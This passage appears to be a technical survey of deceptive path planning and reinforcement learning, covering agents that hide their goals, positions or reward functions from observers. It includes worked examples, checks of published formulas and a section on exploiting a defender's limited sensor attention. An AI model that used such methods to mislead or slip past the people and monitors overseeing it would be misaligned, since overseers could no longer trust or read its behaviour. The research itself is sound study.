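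The number of state-belief pairs is finite only if there are finitely many states and finitely many beliefs. There are three possible beliefs if the observer's belief is just one of three banks, but infinitely many if it is a probability distribution over them. A designer could make the number finite by rounding the probabilities. Rounding to multiples of 0.1, for example, leaves 66 possible distributions.

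The observer's next belief must also depend only on the present state, belief and action. If she remembers that the agent used the same trick an hour ago, the pair (s, B) leaves out information that affects what she will believe next. The designer would have to add that history to the state, which could make the problem far larger.

Some of the observers described earlier fit this framework easily. An observer who uses cost differences assigns probabilities that depend only on the agent's position, so her belief adds no new states. An LSTM network is much harder to include because its prediction depends on the whole route.

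*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) notes that the general definition leaves the designer to choose a function L that balances deception against ordinary reward, and to model the observer's belief. Cao and colleagues use the same definition for repeated journeys and estimate the observer's belief from Q-values.

### When a journey is worth making

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the observer on the example grid expects the agent to go to the decoy D. Deceptive steps don't change her mind. At each truthful step, she realises her mistake with probability 0.2, after which she cannot be fooled again. The agent's reward for arriving at the real goal R is +1 if she is still fooled and −1 if she is not.

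After n truthful steps, she is still fooled with probability 0.8ⁿ, so the expected payoff is

0.8ⁿ − (1 − 0.8ⁿ) = 2 × 0.8ⁿ − 1.

Path A has four truthful steps, so its expected payoff is 2 × 0.41 − 1, or about −0.18. Path C has ten, and its expected payoff is about −0.79. Extent and density also rank path A above path C, but only the payoffs show that the agent should stay at home if it has the choice. Every path on this grid has at least four truthful steps, so the agent loses on average whichever one it takes. If the penalty for being caught were 0.5 instead of 1, path A would have an expected payoff of about +0.11 and the journey would be worthwhile.

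The agent can do better with a policy that depends on the observer's belief as well as its own location. If it can see when she changes her mind, and can turn back for a payoff of 0, it continues only while she is fooled and can be caught only on the step that takes it to R. The expected payoff of path A then becomes 0.8³ × (0.8 − 0.2), or about +0.31.

### The bank robbers

Ornik and Topcu tested their method on a grid with three banks, where the robbers can move one square at a time or stay put. At each step, the police keep their current belief about which bank is the target with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, they reconsider and switch their belief to a bank that the robbers' latest move brought them closer to, picking at random if there are several and keeping their current belief if there are none. Standing at a bank counts as approaching it.

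The robbers gain 10 for every time step they spend at their target while the police expect them at another bank, and lose 10 for every step there once the police have guessed correctly. Unlike the convoy's problem, theirs continues after they arrive. An honest policy takes them straight to the target and keeps them there. The police eventually guess correctly, and the robbers then lose 10 at every step. Ornik and Topcu note that no policy does worse in the long run.

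In the run of the optimal policy that Ornik and Topcu describe, the robbers reach their target after eight steps and stay until the police realise where they are. The robbers take a single loss of 10, then head for another bank. Once the police expect them there, they return to the target and repeat the process. Over 2,000 steps, their average reward approaches about 3.9 per step.

We can roughly check this figure. The police take ten steps on average to notice that the robbers are at the target, so if the police are fooled when a visit starts, the robbers gain about 100 and then lose 10. An average of 3.9 per step implies that each cycle lasts about 23 steps, about half of which the robbers spend away from the target.

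Ornik and Topcu also tried restricting the robbers' movements. Forbidding them to visit either of the other two banks reduced their reward considerably, because it became harder to convince the police that they were heading for one of them. Forbidding only one of these banks made almost no difference, since the robbers could use the other as a decoy.

### What the agent may not know about the observer

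To compute the optimal policy, the agent has to know the observer's current belief, how she updates it, and how her belief affects the reward. Ornik and Topcu consider what happens when the agent doesn't know one of these.

If the robbers cannot tell what the police believe, they can assign a probability to each possible belief and use f to update these probabilities after every move. They then choose the policy with the highest expected reward. They do as well as they would with full knowledge if they know the initial belief and the updates involve no chance, because they can work out every later belief. Otherwise the optimal policy is hard to compute. Ornik and Topcu used an approximation, which earned less than the policy with full knowledge but much more than the honest one. The simulated robbers could also have inferred from a loss of 10 at the target that the police had guessed correctly,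 but they ignored this obvious clue.

If the robbers don't know how the police update their belief, they can specify a range of possible rules and prepare for the worst one. Ornik and Topcu allow the worst rule to change from step to step. This is usually easier to compute than preparing for a rule that is unknown but fixed, and it covers some observers with memory. In their test, the police reconsidered with a probability of 0.1 at each step, but the robbers knew only that the probability was between 0.05 and 0.2.

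The robbers may also be unsure how their reward will depend on what the police believe. In that case, they can replace each uncertain reward with its lowest possible value and solve the problem as before. In the test, the robbers expected a reward between 1 and 20 for each step they spent at the target while the police were fooled, and the actual reward was 10.

The cautious policies for uncertain updates and uncertain rewards each earned about 3.5 per step, compared with 3.9 for full knowledge. Ornik and Topcu attribute the small difference to the problem's simplicity, since the robbers' best plan in every case is to repeat the same cycle of visiting, leaving and returning. Planning confidently for the wrong value can reduce rewards more than caution does. When the robbers planned for a probability of 0.1 and the true value differed by more than 0.1, their rewards could fall significantly.

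### Hiding a position instead of a goal

In Ornik and Topcu's other example, the observer knows the agent's goal but may not know where the agent is. The agent moves on a 5-by-5 grid and earns 10 / (d + 1) per step, where d is its distance from the goal, so it earns the most at the goal itself. If the observer believes that the agent is within one square of its actual position, she reduces the reward to zero.

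The agent can camouflage any move, which subtracts 5 from its reward. The observer always sees an uncamouflaged move, but sees a camouflaged one with probability 0.1. When she misses a move, she believes the agent is still where she last saw it. There are 25 possible positions and 25 possible beliefs, so the planner must handle 625 position-belief pairs.

An agent that never uses camouflage earns nothing, because the observer always knows where it is. Under the optimal policy, the agent approaches the goal in camouflage and stays hidden there until the observer discovers it. It then walks away in plain sight, which draws the observer's attention to another part of the grid, and returns in camouflage. On the goal, a hidden agent earns a reward of 10 minus a camouflage penalty of 5 per step, but at a distance of 1 or more, the penalty is at least as large as the reward. The agent still uses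 camouflage on the way because it expects to make up for any losses once it arrives.

In both examples, the same trick works indefinitely because the observer has no memory of earlier cycles. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge this and suggest studying observers who learn in more advanced ways. They also suggest letting the agent learn about the observer as it acts, which their framework does not yet allow.

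### Optimal deception by linear programming

Savas and colleagues use an observer whose probabilities depend only on the agent's start and current state. They can therefore treat deception as a cost attached to each state and avoid planning over pairs of state and belief.

As before, α sets how much randomness their observer expects from the agent. For each goal G, she calculates a value for every state s,

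V_G(s) = α log Σ e^(Q_G(s, a) / α),

where the sum runs over the available actions. Q_G(s, a) is the expected value of the next state minus the cost of action a. An ordinary value would equal the highest Q-value. This formula gives more credit to a state that offers several good actions.

The probability of G is then proportional to its prior probability multiplied by e^((V_G(s) − V_G(s₁)) / α), where s₁ is the start. Savas and colleagues omit the division by α from this formula, although the division follows from the policy that their observer expects. If α is small, V_G(s) is close to minus the lowest cost from s to G, so V_G(s) − V_G(s₁) is close to minus the cost difference. The model then resembles the observer on the example grid, with 1/α in place of β, except that it also accounts for the number of routes.

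The agent chooses between two costs. For exaggeration, the cost of a step is 1 minus the simulation gap. For ambiguity, the cost is

Σ |P(G) − P(G′)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of candidate goals. It is zero when the observer considers all the goals equally likely. The agent must still reach its real goal with the highest probability that the environment allows, and it minimises the total cost along the way.

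Nearly every step adds to this total, so an agent that minimised it would have little reason to take a long detour. Savas and colleagues therefore multiply the cost of each step by γᵈ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 and d is the smallest number of steps from the start to the agent's present state. When γ is below 1, revealing the goal far from the start adds less to the total than revealing it near the start.

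We can see the effect on the example grid, with the same observer as before, by comparing path A with a longer path. The longer path continues along the bottom row to (9,0), goes up to (9,4) and then left to R.

| | Path A | Longer path |
|---|---|---|
| Number of moves | 10 | 16 |
| Total exaggeration cost, γ = 1 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| Total exaggeration cost, γ = 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Without discounting, path A has the lower total penalty. With γ = 0.8, the longer path does, because its exposed squares are further from the start. The discount depends on distance from the start, not elapsed time, so the agent cannot reduce the penalty by waiting before it crosses those squares.

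### How the linear programme works

A linear programme is a problem of minimising a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Standard software can find the best solution even when there are many variables. Savas and colleagues use one variable x(s, a) for each pair of state and action, which represents the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The planner

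1. finds the values of x with the lowest total deception cost, subject to two constraints: the agent leaves each intermediate state as often as it enters it (counting the start as one entry), and it reaches the real goal with the highest possible probability,
2. solves the problem again with the deception cost fixed at that minimum, this time minimising the total number of steps,
3. turns the result into a policy by choosing each action in proportion to its value of x.

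For example, if the agent expects to go north from a junction 1.5 times and east 0.5 times, it goes north with probability 0.75 each time it is there. Without step 2, the agent could wander needlessly among states where a move carries no penalty. Under exaggeration, these are states where the observer is certain of a decoy. Under ambiguity, they are states where the observer is completely undecided.

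The resulting policy is the best for the chosen observer model and cost, even when actions have random outcomes. Some earlier methods only adjust a path until no small change improves it, so they can miss a very different, more deceptive path. Savas and colleagues leave the effect of errors in the observer model to future work.

The first experiments varied the parameters on small grids with obstacles and two goals, where each move cost 10. With γ = 1 and α of 1 or less, the exaggerating agent avoided the squares where an efficient agent heading for the real goal could be. This misled an observer who expected near-perfect efficiency. As α rose to 5 and 6, the agent moved closer to the decoy, because the observer tolerated small detours more. With α = 6 and γ = 0.8, it took the same route as the simple strategy of visiting the decoy first. Once α reached 20, it took a shortest route to the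 real goal. The ambiguous agent stayed at an equal horizontal distance from both goals for longer when α was 8 than when it was 1 or less, and for longer still when γ was lowered.

Savas and colleagues also planned routes through Manhattan, using real data on traffic speeds. Travel times were random, so they added elapsed time to the agent's state in half-minute steps to let the planner enforce a deadline. This makes the planning problem larger, because each location needs 60 time values for a 30-minute limit and 80 for a 40-minute limit. The agent had to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. With 30 minutes available, it followed a shortest route because it had no time for a detour. With 40 minutes, it crossed to the other side of the road network and approached the decoy before turning to its real goal. This case study shows that the planner can handle a real road network,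 but it didn't test whether people would be fooled, which Savas and colleagues studied separately with human participants on small grids.

### Observers who can block the road

The observer in the Manhattan example only watches. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues) lets her intervene once by closing roads or raising their travel cost. She has a fixed list of interventions and chooses the one she expects to increase the agent's travel cost the most.

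Let J(i, G) be the agent's cost of reaching goal G after intervention i, and let b(G) be the probability that the observer assigns to G. She chooses the intervention with the highest expected cost,

Σ b(G) J(i, G),

where the sum runs over the candidate goals. The agent can use this in two ways. It can minimise the highest expected cost that the observer thinks she can impose, which Suttle and colleagues associate with ambiguity. Or it can minimise the cost that her choice would actually impose on it, given its real goal, which they associate with exaggeration.

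A made-up example shows how this differs from the scores discussed earlier. The observer can block either the road to R or the road to D, with these results:

| Intervention | Cost of reaching R | Cost of reaching D |
|---|---|---|
| Block the road to R | 20 | 10 |
| Block the road to D | 10 | 16 |

Suppose the observer gives R a probability of p. She expects the agent's cost to be 10 + 10p if she blocks the road to R and 16 − 6p if she blocks the road to D, so she blocks the road to R when p is above 0.375. If she is undecided, with p = 0.5, the agent's cost is 20. Once p is below 0.375, the cost is 10 and further deception doesn't reduce it. For example, lowering p from 0.37 to 0.001 would raise the simulation gap from 0.26 to 0.998 but leave the cost at 10.

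The highest cost that the observer can expect to impose is smallest at p = 0.375, where she expects either intervention to impose a cost of 13.75. To be ambiguous in this sense, the agent therefore aims to make her indifferent between interventions rather than between goals.

Suttle and colleagues plan routes with the same observer model and pair of linear programmes as Savas and colleagues, but replace the deception cost with one of these two objectives. They first have to calculate a travel cost for every combination of intervention and goal, so the preparation grows in proportion to the number of interventions. They calculate these costs from the agent's starting point, so the planner does not account for how much harder an obstacle is to avoid once the agent is close to it. Their paper also sets the travel cost equal to the value V_G at the start, which has the opposite sign, so a reader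 has to reverse the sign for the method to work as described.

### Results with an intervening observer

Suttle and colleagues compared their method with the passive-observer planner of Savas and colleagues and with a conservative planner that ignores the observer's beliefs and minimises the agent's worst-case cost. The conservative planner must track which interventions the agent knows about, so each additional intervention can double its computing time.

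The comparison used two grids on which the observer could place one obstacle at any of several marked points. On the first grid, the new policies made the agent feint towards a point on the right, where an obstacle would have left its shortest route open. The passive-observer planner mostly returned shortest paths on this grid. On the second grid, the observer could make only two of the goals harder to reach. The passive-observer planner still made detours to confuse her about the other goals, which added distance without influencing where she placed the obstacle.

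In the main test, the agent followed its deceptive policy until the observer intervened, then took the shortest remaining route to its goal. The new method had the clearest advantage when the observer intervened during a "critical deception window", when the agent's movements strongly affect the observer's belief and her choice strongly affects the agent's total cost. This window ran from steps 1 to 5 on one grid and from steps 19 to 30 on the other.

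On the grid with the early window, the new policies gave shorter total paths than the passive-observer methods during that window, and did at least about as well as the conservative planner. On the other grid, they beat exaggeration throughout the window but beat ambiguity only until step 26. Outside the window, the passive-observer methods sometimes did better. The results were averages over ten values of the discount factor γ, so they do not show how the methods would compare if each were carefully tuned. Suttle and colleagues call for more extensive tests.

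### Deceiving an opponent with limited attention

The observers in these route-planning examples see every step, but a real observer may have to decide where to look. In *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025) study a two-player game in which a defender can use only some of its sensors at a time and an attacker exploits what the defender misses. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker misleads the defender about the current state, such as the attacker's own position, rather than hiding a goal.

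The defender assumes that the attacker follows an equilibrium policy, one that would be its best choice if both sides could see everything. It uses this assumption to predict the attacker's moves and sensor readings to correct its predictions. To choose sensors, it tries to minimise

Σ H(s) Δ(s),

where the sum runs over all states of the game. H(s) is the defender's expected remaining uncertainty about whether the game is in state s, and Δ(s) is the difference in expected reward between its best and worst choices there. The defender thus ignores uncertainty that would not affect its decisions. Karabag and colleagues compare it to a driver who slows down when the car in front does and doesn't need to know the speed of every other car.

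The defender adds sensors one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces this sum the most, until it reaches its limit. Karabag and colleagues prove that if the sum stays at or below u at every step, limited sight reduces the defender's total reward by at most u / (1 − γ) on average, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and u = 0.01, the average loss is at most 1. The guarantee requires the defender's initial belief to be accurate and the attacker to behave as the defender expects.

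A deceptive attacker breaks the second condition. At each step, it

1. works out the defender's belief, which requires knowing the defender's sensor readings,
2. uses this belief to predict how the defender will choose its next move,
3. picks the action that is worst for the defender, assuming that both sides will see everything and play their equilibrium policies from the next step onwards.

Karabag and colleagues prove that the defender's expected reward against this attacker is at most the value of the game with full information. On average, the attacker therefore does at least as well as it could against a defender who sees everything.

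One example of the method uses an 11-by-11 grid. The defender moves along the top row, and the attacker tries to reach that row as far from the defender as possible. When the attacker arrives, the defender's reward is minus the horizontal distance between them. At each step, the defender can measure either the attacker's horizontal or its vertical position, and each sensor is accurate 70% of the time. With full information, the game is worth −0.894 to the defender. With limited sensors, the defender's average reward was −0.958 against an attacker who followed the equilibrium policy and −2.876 against the deceptive attacker.

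The equilibrium attacker makes its sideways moves late, when the defender has little time to respond. The defender therefore rarely checks the attacker's horizontal position during the first six steps, which is when the deceptive attacker moves sideways. By step 8, the defender is checking the horizontal position more often. The sensor is usually right, but the defender treats unexpected readings as noise because they conflict with its assumption about the attacker. The defender's belief becomes more accurate only after repeated readings, and by then the defender has lost time.

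Karabag and colleagues also generated 100 random games, each with ten states, four actions per player and ten sensors. The deceptive attacker reduced the defender's average reward under every sensor-selection method they tried, except when the defender had full information. The defender did better when it chose sensors by the weighted sum than when it chose them at random or only to minimise its uncertainty about the state. It also did better with more sensors.

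The attacker plans only one step ahead, so it can miss a deception whose benefit comes later. Karabag and colleagues give an example in which the attacker first chooses between left and right, and the defender then earns a reward at every step if it responds correctly. The defender expects the attacker to go right, because a correct response there is worth slightly less. If a correct response is worth 0.9 on the right and 1 on the left, and γ = 0.9, the defender earns 8.1 in total when the attacker goes right. When the attacker goes left, the defender chooses a sensor that cannot tell left from right, keeps responding incorrectly and earns nothing.

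But under its rule, the attacker assumes that the defender will see everything from the next step on, so it expects going left to give the defender 9 and goes right. Looking two steps ahead would be enough to find the deception in this example, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps because the attacker has to consider every combination of actions, outcomes and sensor readings.

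## Choosing deceptive actions from learned values

The planners of Ornik and Topcu and of Savas and colleagues compute a complete policy before the agent sets off, which requires knowing every transition probability. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the agent instead chooses one action at a time, using Q-values it already has. They assume that someone has trained a separate set of Q-values for each candidate goal, as for an honest agent pursuing that goal, so deception affects only how the agent chooses its next action.

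One approach is a belief-induced reward, which adds a weighted deception score to the ordinary reward. The weight is hard to choose because the two quantities have very different scales. A delivery might earn 10,000 points, while entropy over three goals is at most about 1.58 bits. The ambiguity model and the irrationality model both avoid adding raw rewards to a deception score.

### The ambiguity model

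Liu and colleagues give the example of an escort driver in Paris with three possible destinations. The driver takes a road that makes some progress towards all three, although it is not the best road to any of them. When he finally has to turn, he gives away that he is not going to one of the destinations, but his new road still suits the other two. The ambiguity model chooses actions in the same way. At each step, the agent

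1. keeps only the actions that make progress towards the real goal,
2. uses the Q-values to work out what probabilities the observer would assign to the goals after each of these actions,
3. leaves out any decoy that the action would lead away from,
4. picks the action that gives the highest entropy over the remaining goals.

Step 3 stops the agent from trying to keep every decoy plausible for the whole journey. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent without this step zigzags from left to right. With it, the agent drops one decoy at each of three turns and takes a shorter path. A parameter δ sets how readily the agent drops a decoy. The agent reconsiders all the decoys at every step, so it can restore one it dropped earlier.

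Suppose the agent on the example grid has walked along the bottom row to (3,0), which is 7 moves from both its real goal R and the decoy D. The reward for arrival is 10,000, each move carries a penalty of 1, and there is no discounting. The table below shows the agent's options, leaving out step 3.

| Move | Q-value for R | Q-value for D | Probability of R afterwards | Entropy, in bits | Closer to R? |
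|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,993 | 9,993 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Up | 9,993 | 9,991 | 0.88 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Left | 9,991 | 9,991 | 0.50 | 1.00 | No |

Moving left is as ambiguous as moving right because it is equally bad for both goals, but step 1 rules it out, so the agent moves right. It keeps moving right until (6,0), where only a move up brings it closer to R, so the model produces path A.

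On a plain grid like this one, the model can only produce shortest paths, because any move that isn't on a shortest path takes the agent further from R. Diagonal moves give the agent more freedom. If a diagonal move has length √2 and the real goal is mostly to the north and slightly to the east, a step east has length 1 but shortens the remaining journey by only 0.41. The step still brings the agent closer to the goal, so the agent can take a somewhat longer path to keep its goal ambiguous.

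The rule measures entropy only one step ahead. The Q-values include all later rewards but not later entropy, so an ambiguous step may leave the agent with only revealing steps to choose from. Liu and colleagues describe both of their methods as lacking an explicit model of the observer. This is hardly true of the ambiguity model, which calculates the beliefs of a cost-based observer in step 2.

### Errors in the printed formulas

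Liu and colleagues write that the agent maximises entropy when choosing an action, but their formula minimises it. At (3,0), the formula would make the agent move up, which is the most revealing move available. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) gives the rule correctly.

The formula for the observer's probabilities also needs correcting. It rescales the goals' scores to total 1 and then multiplies them by the prior probabilities, so the results no longer total 1 and have to be rescaled again. If the priors are equal, the mistake doesn't affect which action has the highest entropy, but otherwise it can. Suppose the observer initially gives R a probability of 0.9. The first action suits both goals equally, and the second has a Q-value for R that is 2 below the best. The printed formula scores them at 0.73 and 0.65, so the agent would pick the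 first. The correct entropies are 0.47 and 0.99 bits, so it should pick the second. Lewis and Miller repeat this formula, as do Cao and colleagues.

The text and the printed definition also differ on the test for progress. In the text, an action's gain is negative when the action leads away from a goal, but the printed definition gives moving left from (3,0) a gain of 9,989 for R. With that definition, the test would exclude no actions here. The worked example above uses the text's description.

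### The irrationality model

The other method makes the agent hard to read by mixing in behaviour that makes sense for none of the goals. It adapts Masters and Sardina's recogniser for irrational agents. For each goal, the agent keeps the same running total of Q-value differences as Liu and colleagues' observer, which is zero for perfectly efficient behaviour and negative otherwise. Its irrationality is

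1 − (the highest of these totals).

Behaviour that is efficient for even one goal therefore counts as rational. The agent then picks the action with the highest value of

(1 − α) × (Q-value for the real goal) + α × (irrationality),

where the Q-values are first rescaled so that the worst available action has 0 and the best has 1. The weight α runs from 0, for an honest agent, to 1.

At (3,0), moving right or up has a rescaled Q-value of 1 and an irrationality of 1, so both moves score 1 for any weight α. Moving left has a rescaled Q-value of 0 and an irrationality of 3, so it scores 3α. With α = 0.3, moving left scores 0.9, so the agent makes an efficient move. With α = 0.5, moving left scores 1.5, so the agent moves away from both goals.

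The rule scores right and up equally, even though moving up reveals R. It rewards the agent for looking irrational but doesn't favour an ambiguous efficient move over a revealing one. The formula also has no limit on irrationality, so an agent with α = 0.5 on this grid would keep turning back towards the left edge and never reach its goal. Liu and colleagues' agents did reach their goals, so their program presumably limits the bonus in some way that the formula omits.

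### Tests on maps and in Pacman

Liu and colleagues tested both models on 40 path-planning problems, with eight arrangements of start and goals on each of five maps. The maps ranged from an empty 49-by-49 grid to a 100-by-100 grid full of rooms and corridors, and had three or five candidate goals. They also tested the models on ten maps from a version of Pacman. They calculated the Q-values for the path-planning problems from a known model of the map, using a standard method called value iteration, while the Pacman agent learned its Q-values from experience.

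The experiment compared an honest agent, the ambiguity model with δ = 0, and the irrationality model with two different weights. The smaller weight was 0.3. The larger is given as 0.5 in the description of the experiment and in the discussion of path costs, but as 0.6 in the statistical results, so one of these figures must be a mistake. A naive recogniser served as the observer. The table gives the simulation gap, averaged along each path and then across paths.

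| Agent | Mean simulation gap | Standard deviation | p-value against the honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | 0.17 | – |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Irrationality, α = 0.3 | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.009 |
| Irrationality, α = 0.5 or 0.6 | −0.009 | 0.21 | under 0.001 |

All four means are negative, so on average the observer still favoured the real goal. For the most irrational agent, the mean is close to a tie and the standard deviation is large, so the observer probably favoured a decoy on nearly half the maps. The evidence for the ambiguity model is weaker, because its p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after the usual correction for three comparisons against the same honest agent. However, the reported figures fit a test that treats the agents' results as unrelated. Because all the agents faced the same maps, a map-by-map comparison might have shown a clearer difference.

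Path length also makes the models harder to rank. The ambiguity model produced shorter paths than either version of the irrationality model, and some paths with the larger irrationality weight were more than four times as long as the honest ones. Some of the irrational agent's advantage may come from these extra steps, because undecided wandering improves the average without hiding the rest of the journey, as with the agent that paces before taking path A.

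The ambiguity model's paths were slightly longer with five goals than with three, because more decoys pulled the agent off course. Liu and colleagues suggest using only some of the decoys when arriving quickly matters. They found the observer easier to deceive in Pacman than in path planning, where approaching a single destination eventually rules out every other goal. The agents were also deceptive in an experiment with 69 human participants.

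### Learning without a model of the environment

Value iteration needs a complete description of the environment. Without one, an agent has to learn its Q-values by trial and error, which is called model-free learning. Lewis and Miller found that the ambiguity model worked less well in their tests with Q-values learned this way than with those from value iteration, although in principle it should work equally well with both because it only requires Q-values.

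The agent made moves that were neither deceptive nor useful because its Q-values were inaccurate along deceptive paths. In some cases it wandered in circles or never reached its goal. Each set of Q-values came from an honest learner that practised reaching its own goal and so spent most of its time on efficient routes there. A deceptive path runs between these routes, through places that none of the learners had visited often.

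The problem may not affect every learned Q-function. Lewis and Miller describe the original evaluation as relying on value iteration, but Liu and colleagues' Pacman agent used a model-free method and was still deceptive. It calculated its Q-values as weighted sums of game features. The same weights apply in every state, so what the agent learned on honest routes may have carried over to other parts of the map.

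Lewis and Miller's solution, the deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM), trains all the learners together while the agent behaves deceptively. Each learner has one network that proposes actions and another that estimates their Q-values. At every step of training,

1. each learner proposes an action for its own goal,
2. the agent discards proposals that make too little progress towards the real goal,
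3. it calculates the entropy that each remaining action would produce,
4. it picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(entropy / τ),
5. every learner stores the result, together with the reward that its own goal would have given.

The temperature τ starts at 1 and falls by 10% after each training episode. For two actions with entropies of 1.00 and 0.53 bits, such as moving right and up from (3,0), the more ambiguous one is 1.6 times as likely to be chosen at first and more than 100 times as likely after 22 episodes. Early randomness matters because the first Q-values are poor. Without it, a learner with unusually large Q-values would have its proposals chosen too often, collect more rewards and become still more dominant.

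Because the agent compares only one proposal per goal, DEAM also works when there are infinitely many possible actions, such as every combination of speed and direction. However, the most ambiguous action may not be among the proposals.

Lewis and Miller used the same 40 path-planning problems as Liu and colleagues. They also ran a version of Nichols and colleagues' pirate test, in which a pirate heads for the goal to which the recogniser assigns the highest probability. The agents trained for 2.4 million steps on maps with three goals and 3 million steps on maps with five.

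| Agent | Mean probability of real goal | Mean path cost | Steps after last deceptive point | Caught by pirate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.74 | 60.6 | 29.0 | 64.5% |
| Ambiguity, value iteration | 0.65 | 69.7 | 21.8 | 57.1% |
| Ambiguity, model-free | 0.61 | 124 | 80.0 | 79.5% |
| DEAM | 0.62 | 76.1 | 24.9 | 54.0% |

The model-free ambiguity agent has the lowest probability for the real goal partly because it sometimes failed to reach it, and it also did badly on path cost and losses to the pirate. DEAM was about as deceptive as the version with a full model of the map, and its behaviour settled after roughly 70% of the training. Based on these means, DEAM's paths cost 1.26 times as much as honest ones, compared with 2.05 times for the model-free ambiguity agent. The paper's introduction gives 1.1 and 1.6 times, perhaps because those figures use a different average. The results were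 similar in a continuous environment, where DEAM's average path cost was 69.5 and the model-free ambiguity agent's was 131.

Even for DEAM, the recogniser gave the real goal an average probability of more than one half. The pirate caught DEAM only about a sixth less often than it caught the honest agent, whereas the deceptive paths of Nichols and colleagues had roughly halved the pirate's success in their setting. Lewis and Miller identify two kinds of deceptive move that helped the pirate. Some lowered the real goal's probability without changing which goal ranked first, so the agent lost time while the pirate stayed on course. Others sent the pirate towards a decoy that lay on the pirate's way to the real goal. To avoid the second kind, an agent would need to know where the pirate is, and DEAM doesn't.

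### One policy for many maps

All of these agents learn values for particular goals on a particular map, so moving a wall or a goal means training them again. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) trained policies that work on maps the agent has never seen.

A graph neural network computes a set of numbers for each node of a graph by combining the node's own data with its neighbours'. Each layer repeats this, so after four layers a node's numbers can depend on anything within four edges. The network uses the same weights at every node, so it can run on a graph of any size or shape. For each nearby node, Fatemi and colleagues' agent receives four pieces of data: whether it has been there before, the distances from the node to the real goal and to a single decoy, and the time left before a deadline. On the grids,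 the distances are shortest-path lengths, and calculating them requires the whole map, although Fatemi and colleagues describe the agent's perception as local.

During training, the agent earns

- a deception bonus the first time it visits a node,
- 1 for reaching its real goal,
- −1 for missing the deadline.

The agent earns nothing for revisiting a node, so it can't raise its score by pacing back and forth. It also loses all its deception bonuses if it reaches the goal late. Without that rule, a few steps near the decoy could be worth more than reaching the goal.

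For exaggeration, the bonus is the simulation gap, calculated with Savas and colleagues' observer. For ambiguity, Fatemi and colleagues first tried the measure that Savas and colleagues use, but the agent had trouble learning from it, probably because it changes too little far from the goals. They replaced it with

1 − |distance to decoy − distance to real goal| / (distance between the two goals).

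At (3,0) on the example grid, the agent is equally far from R and D, so the bonus is 1. At (3,1) the bonus is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and at D it is 0. Like the ambiguity term of Fang and colleagues, the bonus compares distances without considering where the agent started, so a high bonus does not guarantee that the observer is undecided.

The training maps were three 8-by-8 grids and three 16-by-16 grids. In each of 98,304 episodes, the program randomly drew a map, a start, a real goal, a decoy and a deadline. The deadline fell between the length of the shortest path and the length of a detour via the decoy, which on the example grid would be between 10 and 18 moves. Training with different deadlines taught the agent to be more deceptive when it had more time, so an operator can adjust its behaviour during a journey by changing the deadline. In one test, the agent took the shortest path when it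 had no spare time, and its paths became progressively more deceptive with 30, 60 and 90 extra steps.

Fatemi and colleagues ran the policies on larger, unfamiliar grids with a deadline of one and a half times the shortest path. All the exaggerating paths shown pass the decoy first, and the ambiguous ones delay committing to a goal. They then used the same policies, without further training, in a simulated forest where the agent can move continuously. The agent detects nearby trees and builds a graph of the lines midway between them. It moved towards the decoy as intended, and made wider detours when it had more time. When Fatemi and colleagues replaced the decoy partway through, the agent sometimes took an S-shaped path, first towards the old decoy and then the new one.

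These results are promising but are mostly presented as pictures. Fatemi and colleagues chose the starts and goals on the unfamiliar grids by hand to show the policies at their best, and they used only one decoy. They don't report how often a recogniser identified the real goal on those grids, or how close the paths came to the optimal paths a linear programme would find.

Not all later work uses learned policies. Suttle and Sadler's 2025 paper, *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, returned to linear programming to plan against observers who can block roads. Fang and colleagues' 2026 planner needs no training and adapts to changes by planning a few steps at a time. Cao and colleagues, also in 2026, still used reinforcement learning. They first trained their agent to imitate the ambiguity model's paths, then continued training it because the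 original model's deception becomes less effective against an observer who learns.

### Hiding the reward function itself

Liu and colleagues assume that the observer has a short list of possible goals and sees one journey. An observer who sees many journeys does not need the list, because she can use inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the agent's reward function from repeated examples of its behaviour. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) argues that earlier deceptive planners optimise a single trajectory and so reveal information about the reward across several trajectories.

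Chirra and colleagues' proof concerns a related method that makes the agent's actions as random as possible while keeping its expected reward above a set minimum. They show that an observer who knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state can recover a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This holds however low the minimum is, provided the agent does better than acting completely at random. The ambiguity model instead maximises the observer's uncertainty about the goal, and may do so with completely predictable actions.

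With extra randomness, the agent still chooses better actions more often. If it chooses one route 51% of the time and another 49%, an observer can tell which is worth more, though she needs more examples than she would if the agent chose less randomly.

Chirra and colleagues therefore propose simulation. Their agent receives an "anti-reward" for avoiding the best routes, again with a guaranteed minimum of real reward. An observer who assumes the agent is behaving sensibly will then overvalue the routes it takes. They report that this protected the reward function better than earlier methods on several benchmark problems, including against observers who allowed for deception.

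*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes three results such an agent might aim for. Diversionary deception succeeds if the observer reaches any wrong conclusion about the goal. Targeted deception succeeds if she settles on a particular false goal, and equivocal deception succeeds if she considers the real goal and a chosen false one equally likely. The ambiguity model is closest to equivocal deception. An agent with Chirra and colleagues' anti-reward misleads the observer about which routes are valuable, but a designer who needs her to watch one particular wrong place would need targeted deception.

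## Observers who expect to be deceived

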